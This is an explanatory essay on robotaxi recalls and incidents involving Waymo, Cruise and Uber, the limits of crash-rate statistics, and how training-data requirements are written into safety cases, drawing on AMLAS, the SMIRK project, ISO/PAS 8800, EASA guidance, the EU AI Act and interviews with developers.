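American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars were reported to have driven past such buses. NHTSA's investigation notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), dated 17 October, cites media reports as the reason for the investigation. In December, Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

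The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), leaves the cause field blank but describes the mechanism elsewhere. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, which include school buses. In a software release on 20 August 2025, it changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, a car that had stopped for a school bus, or was about to, sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle and drove on.

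The rule about priority vehicles had been in the software earlier without having this effect, so the filing implies that the fault came from combining the old rule with the new predictions. School buses were probably not simply missing from the training data, because the cars did stop for them, or at least slowed down. The training data could still be at fault if the new prediction method relied on a retrained model, which might have become worse at handling stopped school buses while improving on average. But "changes to the method" could equally mean new code, and Waymo's correction changed the priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outweighed staying stopped for a bus.

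Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent its remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, and nobody was hit.

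A count of violations would group this incident with those from the previous autumn, even though a human's answer directly contributed to it. It is unclear why the car needed help with a bus that had flashing lights and two extended stop arms in clear daylight. Its perception component may have been uncertain, and more training examples might have resolved that uncertainty. The software may also have been set to request confirmation in every such case.

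In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the agency also wants to establish what caused the later incidents. The safety board's investigation is also open, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

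### Flooded roads and closed freeways

Two recalls in 2026 concerned conditions that a car could handle badly even if it judged every other road user correctly. The first involved standing water. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo's software might slow the car and then drive it into water on faster roads. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something, but NHTSA does not say what in its letter. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps.

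The second recall concerned construction zones on freeways. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. If most of the roadworks in its training data were on city streets, where traffic is slower and closures look different, the move to freeways would have created a bias in proportions without any change to the software. This explanation is plausible, but the public record does not confirm it.

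CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* describes several cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo robotaxis did not recognize closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. One couple's robotaxi drove through a construction zone with police in pursuit. Waymo suspended freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's recall letter, the software may let a car enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed", and a planned update will detect such zones and avoid them.

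Waymo's cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of them entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

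Of all these cases, the construction-zone failures seem most like a perception gap because the official remedy is better detection, but that remedy does not establish the cause. The software might have detected the cones and signs correctly but misjudged which lanes they closed, or it might have relied on a map that did not include the closure. The return of the problem after Waymo's first corrections shows only that those corrections were incomplete. Engineers can miss some closure layouts whether they add training examples or amend a rule.

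Some collisions may involve no defect. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. NHTSA (2026) reports that the child had minor injuries, and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Training data cannot enable a camera to see through a parked vehicle, but better data might teach a planner to drive more slowly past parked cars outside a school. Investigators will therefore need to know how fast the car was going and when the child first became visible.

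### What crash rates measure

Waymo's defenders can point to its overall record. The company claims that its cars, over the miles they have driven without a human driver, have had 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause injury than human-driven vehicles. Potter (2026) cites these figures in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* without giving the mileage, the method of comparison or margins of error.

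A percentage reduction in crashes is hard to interpret without knowing the distance driven and how the human crash rate was estimated. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 serious crashes over the same distance and the robotaxis had 5. The reduction is 95 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 88 to 98 percent. Over a fifth of that distance, with 20 expected crashes and 1 actual crash, the reduction would still be 95 percent, but the interval would be about 72 to almost 100 percent. Neither interval includes uncertainty in the human rate, which depends on how completely people report minor collisions and on which roads are compared, since freeways and city streets differ in crashes per mile.

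Raw counts are even easier to misread. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, but Waymo also has by far the largest robotaxi service. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's accidents in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as it put more cars on the road, while its crash rate per million miles was falling.

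A crash count also combines crashes the car causes with crashes caused by others. Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and minor incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the death in Tempe. In 33, another vehicle struck the test car, most often from behind. The test car struck something in only 2, a bent bollard and a parked car. Nobody could have learned from these incidents that the system had a problem with pedestrians away from crosswalks.

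A low crash rate can be accurate even when the training data has a serious gap, because rare situations have little weight in an average. Crash statistics also leave out dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions from the school-bus fault, and no injuries or collisions in the recent construction-zone incidents on Route 101. But 12 passes without a collision are weak evidence of safety. If the passes are independent, they are compatible, by the usual 95 percent standard, with a collision risk as high as 22 percent per pass. The real risk is probably much lower, since there is often no child in the road when a car passes, but the crash record cannot establish that.

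Long averages also have the weakness of combining different software versions. The school-bus fault appeared with a release in August 2025 and, by Waymo's account, was gone from the fleet by mid-November. Years of driving on earlier software would make the company's record look more certain but contain no information about that fault. The same is true of city-street miles when judging how the cars behave on freeways. California's DMV took account of this difference when it barred Waymo from freeways but still allowed it to operate on surface streets.

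### Why the cause usually stays open

Public records often show whether a system had to handle a situation. For example, nobody disputes that a robotaxi has to stop for a school bus. But to show that a gap or bias in the training data caused the car's error, an investigator needs the dataset, or at least a description of it.

Without that access, the outward behaviour is poor evidence. The effect of any observation on two competing explanations is

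odds afterwards = odds before × P(observation if data fault) / P(observation if other cause)

A wrong prediction for the towed pickup is about equally likely whether the training data lacked such vehicles or a rule for how they move was wrong, so the error is little evidence for one explanation over the other. Cruise's cars encountered articulated buses daily, which would be very unlikely if the training data had no such buses. Those encounters are therefore strong evidence against that explanation, but hardly any against the narrower one that the data lacked a bus braking with its front section hidden.

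Investigators had much more to work with in the Tempe case. Uber gave the safety board its recorded data and replayed the sensor readings on request, and an Uber employee joined the group that examined the automation. The board could therefore identify the rules that produced the wrong path. Recall filings, by contrast, come from the manufacturer, and Waymo's and Cruise's descriptions of their defects fit many kinds of cause. The companies have understandable reasons to write no more than they must, since training data is expensive to collect and a detailed admission could help someone suing them.

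None of the three recall filings names training data as the cause. This is weak evidence of how common such faults are, because a form with an empty cause field doesn't show whether the fault was in a dataset or in the code. Recalls are also an uneven sample of faults, because a cautious company may issue more of them than a careless one. Cruise expected voluntary recalls to become commonplace as companies correct software across whole fleets. Before Waymo recalled its software over the school buses, its safety board considered how often human drivers pass them illegally.

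A company would not have to publish its images to make a causal finding possible. Short answers to specific questions would go a long way:

| Case | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Tempe | How many training examples showed people pushing bicycles at night, away from a crosswalk? |
| Articulated bus | Did the release of January 2023 change the training data, the code or both? |
| Towed pickup | Did the correction consist of new examples or a new rule for towed vehicles? |
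| School buses | Did the new prediction method use a retrained model, and did its examples include stopped school buses? |
| Freeway closures | What share of the training examples of roadworks came from freeways? |

Even full answers would sometimes leave the cause in doubt. If Waymo's training data contained no vehicles towed at an angle, its engineers would still have to test whether adding examples corrected the prediction. They could do this with the sensor recordings from Phoenix, but an outside investigator with only the recall filing couldn't.

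## Data requirements in safety cases, standards and developers' accounts

Outsiders can seldom learn from a recall filing what a company's training data contained. The company's engineers could easily answer questions about the data if they had written down, before the first recording drive, what it must contain and why. A written list might also prevent some gaps, because colleagues can notice a missing situation while it is still easy to add. It is less certain that a list would have helped the invented carmaker, since its engineers could also have forgotten to list wheelchair users at dusk.

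### From a hazard to a data requirement

Researchers at the University of York have published a method for deriving such requirements. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, explain how to build a safety case for a learned component. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The method is mainly for components that engineers train on labelled examples before release. Its route from hazard to data looks like this for a car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

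1. Safety engineers analyse the whole system and find the hazard, such as failing to stop for someone on the crossing. They also decide how much risk is acceptable. AMLAS takes both as given.
2. They give the component a requirement in ordinary language. From 50 metres away, it must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position.
3. They translate this into something measurable. The model must detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 93 percent, for example, and do so throughout a defined range of lighting and whatever a person's pose.
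4. They derive data requirements. One of the guidance's examples calls for images from all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads with headlights and under urban street lighting.
5. They write a report justifying the claim that data of this kind makes it possible to train a model that meets the requirements in step 3.

The engineers then collect three separate datasets: one for developers to train the model, one for them to test their own work, and one for verifying the finished model.

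Hawkins and colleagues want the data requirements to address four properties. *Relevance* means that the data matches the intended use, so a car's training set should not include aerial views of roads. *Completeness* concerns what is missing from the data, and *balance* concerns the proportions of what it contains. The guidance illustrates poor balance with a model for predicting acute kidney failure, where 93.6 percent of the training data came from men. *Accuracy* includes the correctness of the labels. In one study of eye disease, a model made 30 percent fewer errors after three specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of by majority vote.

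The invented carmaker could follow these steps and still miss its gap, because a reviewer could check for dusk and wheelchair users separately unless someone required data on wheelchair users at dusk. The justification report is the natural place to catch this, but Hawkins and colleagues leave the method to expert review and statistical analysis, and an expert who never thinks of the combination will approve the list without it.

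### A published case: SMIRK

Companies rarely publish a complete safety case, but a Swedish project published one for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the system's requirements, data, tests and safety argument. Borg and colleagues believe their work is the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by people other than its creators.

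The operating conditions are deliberately simple. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something harmless, which the team calls "ghost braking". A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract ghost braking. SMIRK therefore has both a detector and a run-time monitor. When the radar registers an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check whether the result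 is physically plausible. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks.

The project wrote 20 data requirements, most of them adapted from an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings. These are typical:

| Property | Typical requirement | How the team checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Every image shows a road that fits the operating conditions, from the car's point of view | Code reviews and a manual look at a sample |
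| Completeness | The images include all types of pedestrian, all viewing angles of an upright person and distances from 10 to 100 metres | Plots of distances, positions and box shapes |
| Balance | The mix of people is fair with respect to gender and age | Comparison with Swedish population and accident figures |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole person and is at most 10 percent too large in any dimension | The simulator supplies the true outlines |

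The earlier study asked for a "sufficient" range of environmental conditions. Borg and colleagues found that word too vague and asked for the complete range instead. This is an improvement, but the requirement is much easier to meet when the complete range covers only one kind of weather at one time of day.

The requirement to include "all types of pedestrian" is less satisfactory, because the team took the types from the simulator's catalogue of figures. The catalogue contains men and women in three styles of clothing, a child and a construction worker. The child is always a boy and the construction worker is always a man. The requirement therefore covers only the types of person that the simulator can draw, and the data were almost certain to meet it.

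Another requirement limits SMIRK to people who are upright. Borg and colleagues state that they did not design it for anyone sitting or lying on the road, which presumably excludes wheelchair users, and the operating conditions already exclude dusk. So SMIRK has much the same gap as the invented carmaker's detector, but anyone can read about SMIRK's gap and object to it before the system goes on the road.

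### What the tests found

The developers split the simulator's figures between the three datasets. The training images show only three adults: a man in casual clothes, a woman in business casual and a man in a suit. The verification images show a woman in business clothes, the child and the construction worker. They did not reuse figures across datasets because the images were otherwise so alike that a shared figure would have made the test too easy.

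This is a sensible way to test whether a detector can recognize new people, but it affects what the data requirements mean. Children make up 12.5 percent of the whole collection, close to their 12 percent share of pedestrian deaths in the Swedish figures, but there are none in the training data. A check of the whole collection for completeness and balance can miss this omission, so a data requirement needs to specify which of the three datasets it applies to.

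On the verification data, Borg and colleagues report the following results:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector and monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

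The detector alone produced too many false detections. The monitor corrected this but also caused the system to miss many more pedestrians. With the monitor, every figure was still within the limit in the table, and the team concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements.

The limit in the last row is doubtful. The requirements state that 99 percent of five-image runs must contain no more than one miss, so the limit on runs with more misses should be 1 percent. The results use 3 percent without explaining the change. With the monitor on, SMIRK meets the 3 percent limit but not the 1 percent limit. Either figure may be a mistake, and outsiders can find the discrepancy only because the project published both the requirements and the results.

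The averages also hide a problem with one of the three figures. Each appears in about 67,500 verification images:

| Figure | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the monitor on |
|---|---:|---:|
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

Nearly all of SMIRK's misses of the child occurred at distances over 80 metres, where a child fills only a few pixels. Within 80 metres, it found the child in 99.4 percent of images. So leaving children and construction workers out of the training data did almost no harm to this detector's performance.

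Of the correct detections that the monitor rejected, 2,546 (92 percent) were of the construction worker, most likely because his work clothes look unlike anything the three adults in the training set wear. Borg and colleagues report these counts but discuss the child as the most troublesome case.

By a rough calculation, SMIRK misses the construction worker in 8 to 9 percent of images within 50 metres, above the 7 percent limit that it meets on average. The published totals imply that all the rejected detections were within that range, where each pedestrian figure should appear in about 30,000 images because all of them went through the same scenarios. The 7 percent limit applies to pedestrians in general, but SMIRK must also identify people whatever their appearance, so whether this result violates the requirements depends on how one reads them.

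In complete simulated drives, SMIRK did better. The team ran 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions occurred at least once. SMIRK braked in all of them and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK never braked for the cones, cubes and other shapes that represented harmless objects.

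### How far the claim reaches

Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their safety claim applies to the simulator, where labels are always correct and only scripted objects appear. They found that the detector could not tell pedestrians from simple shapes until they added images of cylinders to the training data. Data from a real country road would include signposts, cows and parked tractors without anyone having to specify them, but the team considers it an open question how to specify harmless objects for simulated data. In the simulator, all pedestrians also had one radar signature and all shapes another, whereas a real radar would not separate them so cleanly.

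The 93 percent figure is less well founded than its precision suggests, because the team took it from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than calculating it from a tolerable number of injured pedestrians. They then confirmed that SMIRK could reach the figure and that it performed well in the simulated drives.

According to *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), most safety cases for perception lack that calculation. The paper cites a template whose sample claims include a maximum number of crashes per million miles for the vehicle and a detector that identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images. The template doesn't show how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate. The paper's own template begins with driving scenarios in which a wrong manoeuvre would cause a crash, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car. Engineers work out which sequences of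 perception mistakes would lead to that manoeuvre. They then set limits on how often the scenario occurs and how often those mistakes occur in it, separately for different conditions that affect perception.

With invented numbers, a much simplified version for the dusk example could go as follows. Someone steps in front of the car once in 10,000 hours of driving, and 5 percent of these encounters happen at dusk. The detector misses the person for too long in 2 percent of encounters at dusk and 0.1 percent of the others. If every such miss causes a crash, the rate per hour is

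0.0001 × (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0000002

or about one crash in 5 million hours. Suppose the carmaker tolerates one in 8 million. If the other figures stay the same, the detector may miss people in only 0.6 percent of encounters at dusk. To demonstrate this with 95 percent confidence, the test set needs 498 separate dusk encounters without a miss.

This data requirement comes with a reason, as AMLAS calls for, but it only determines how much *test* data the carmaker needs. The carmaker still has to find the amount of training data by experiment. The requirement also treats everyone at dusk alike, so the average again hides wheelchair users unless someone adds a separate term for them.

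### Turning properties into measurements

Engineers at the chip company Qualcomm propose a more systematic treatment of datasets in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025). They aim to turn each dataset property in ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI safety in road vehicles, into a measurable constraint. They link each safety requirement for the AI system to measurements of the dataset, and those measurements to the evidence that the dataset passes, so an engineer could trace a requirement about dusk to a count of dusk images. They also use safety analysis to identify which dataset faults could cause a hazard, and derive requirements from the result.

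Abbaspour and colleagues sort the usual specifications for driving datasets into those that concern the annotations (such as the minimum number of different traffic signs, or whether annotators must record that an object is partly hidden) and those that concern the surroundings (such as country, weather, light and type of road). They describe collection as an optimization problem in which engineers try to cover as many combinations of conditions as possible in as few kilometres of driving as possible. Planning for combinations is the right approach to a gap like the carmaker's, if posture is one of the conditions.

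The paper also describes the "data flywheel" that large developers run. Software flags likely mistakes from vehicles in service, annotators label the recordings, and engineers retrain and redeploy the model. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had fed more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving into its flywheel by early 2026. Unlike a written list, a flywheel can find situations that nobody thought to specify. But it finds them after the cars are on the road, and if a detector misses a wheelchair user, the software may have nothing to flag. The two approaches fail in different ways, so a carmaker has good reason to use both.

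### What the rules require

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full international standard. The risks it addresses include a model performing worse in situations its training data does not represent. Carmakers can adopt it voluntarily, and a customer may require it in a contract, but it is not a law. Abbaspour and colleagues regard existing standards as high-level guidance, so they try to supply the measurements themselves.

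The EU aviation regulator, EASA, has set out its expectations in a concept paper, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning at "Level 1", where the software assists a human. EASA expects test data to cover all operating conditions. This is stricter than a general call for representative data, because a reviewer can look for a condition with no test images. Manufacturers can see from the concept paper what EASA is likely to ask for, but it does not have the force of a regulation.

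Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems. Providers must use training, validation and test data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. They must also examine the data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, and identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the act. These duties closely resemble the four properties in AMLAS.

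However, Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, because Article 2 exempts AI systems in products covered by the EU's separate vehicle and aviation legislation from most of the act. Lawmakers must instead take the act's requirements into account when they write new technical rules under that legislation. The date Article 10 takes effect for other high-risk systems is therefore not a deadline for the carmaker's pedestrian detector, and the carmaker's duties depend on what the vehicle rules eventually contain.

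Engineers who follow these documents still have to decide how many dusk images are enough. Borg and colleagues similarly note that the standards they worked with prescribe what a safety case must provide but leave each organization to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

### What researchers have studied

One might suspect that developers rushed machine learning into dangerous applications before anyone had studied the consequences. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, set out to test this. Their survey is a count of publications, so it contains no answers from developers. They searched journals and conferences on safety, software engineering and machine learning from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers, some of which belonged to more than one category:

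| Subject | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Using machine learning in the design of safety-critical systems | 38 |
| The safety of systems that contain machine learning | 36 |
| Using machine learning as a tool to analyse safety | 74 |

The researchers did not find the gap they expected between the first two subjects. They suspected that many papers describe dangerous applications without using the word "safety", so they added two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport. There they found many papers that applied machine learning but almost none about the safety of the result, and one conference had none in six years.

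This supports their suspicion about cars less strongly than it seems to. The researchers searched the two extra conferences for machine-learning terms alone, but everywhere else they also required a word such as "safety" or "risk" in the title. The broader search was bound to find more papers on applications. Specialists may also have published their safety work at safety conferences. And the count ends in 2020, when the number of papers on the safety of learned components was already increasing.

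### What developers say

Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Eight worked at five companies, including a large carmaker, a developer of automated driving and a telecommunications firm. The other two were academics with industry experience. Their roles ranged from writing requirements to managing functional safety. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes and covered how people select training data, how they specify run-time monitors and what makes both difficult. The researchers grouped the answers into 17 challenges.

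Six interviewees said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data, or criteria for when it was complete. One asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another had been told to collect images in varying weather and did not know what that meant. Four said they lacked guidelines for selecting data, and the researchers found that teams often relied on undocumented habits. These teams had something like step 2 of AMLAS, a requirement in ordinary language, and then went straight to collecting images.

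Three interviewees were unsure what conditions the system was intended for. The researchers also list as a challenge that these conditions can depend on the data a team happens to have. AMLAS assumes the opposite, that engineers describe the operating conditions first and then collect data to match. Even a careful project can easily depart from this order. SMIRK's developers, for example, took their types of pedestrian from the simulator's catalogue.

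Five interviewees said that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for machine learning. One complained that ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, does not cover whether data is representative. The study appeared before ISO/PAS 8800, so this complaint may be partly out of date. The question about darkness probably still applies, because each team has to answer it for its own system.

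Five interviewees also had trouble defining what a runtime monitor should measure and what its limits should be. In an extended version of the study, *An empirical investigation of challenges of specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2024) explain that a good data requirement can help. If engineers require a minimum brightness for training images, a monitor can use that minimum as its limit and raise an alarm when the brightness in operation falls below it.

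These accounts are useful for learning what kinds of difficulty exist, but they are poor evidence of how common those difficulties are. The researchers chose the interviewees for their variety, so "six out of ten" is not a reliable estimate for the industry. They also asked about challenges, which prompts people to describe some. Nobody compared the answers with the companies' datasets or documents. Interviewees could report vague requirements, but they could not report that the data lacked a situation nobody at their company had thought of. Thirteen researchers from a joint European project checked the list of challenges, but three of them had also been interviewees. For the extended version, Heyn and colleagues asked six requirements specialists how far they agreed with the recommendations, which does not test whether the recommendations work.

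Some of the gap between documents and practice has little to do with engineering. One of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees treated a model as a black box because the supplier would not reveal the details. A carmaker in that position cannot check the supplier's training data against a list of requirements. Industrial partners in the SMIRK project were similarly reluctant, although its system existed only in a simulator. They did not want their names attached to anything that might imply liability. Borg and colleagues report that such legal discussions can halt a research project, and that they went ahead only after largely removing the record of which partner had contributed what.
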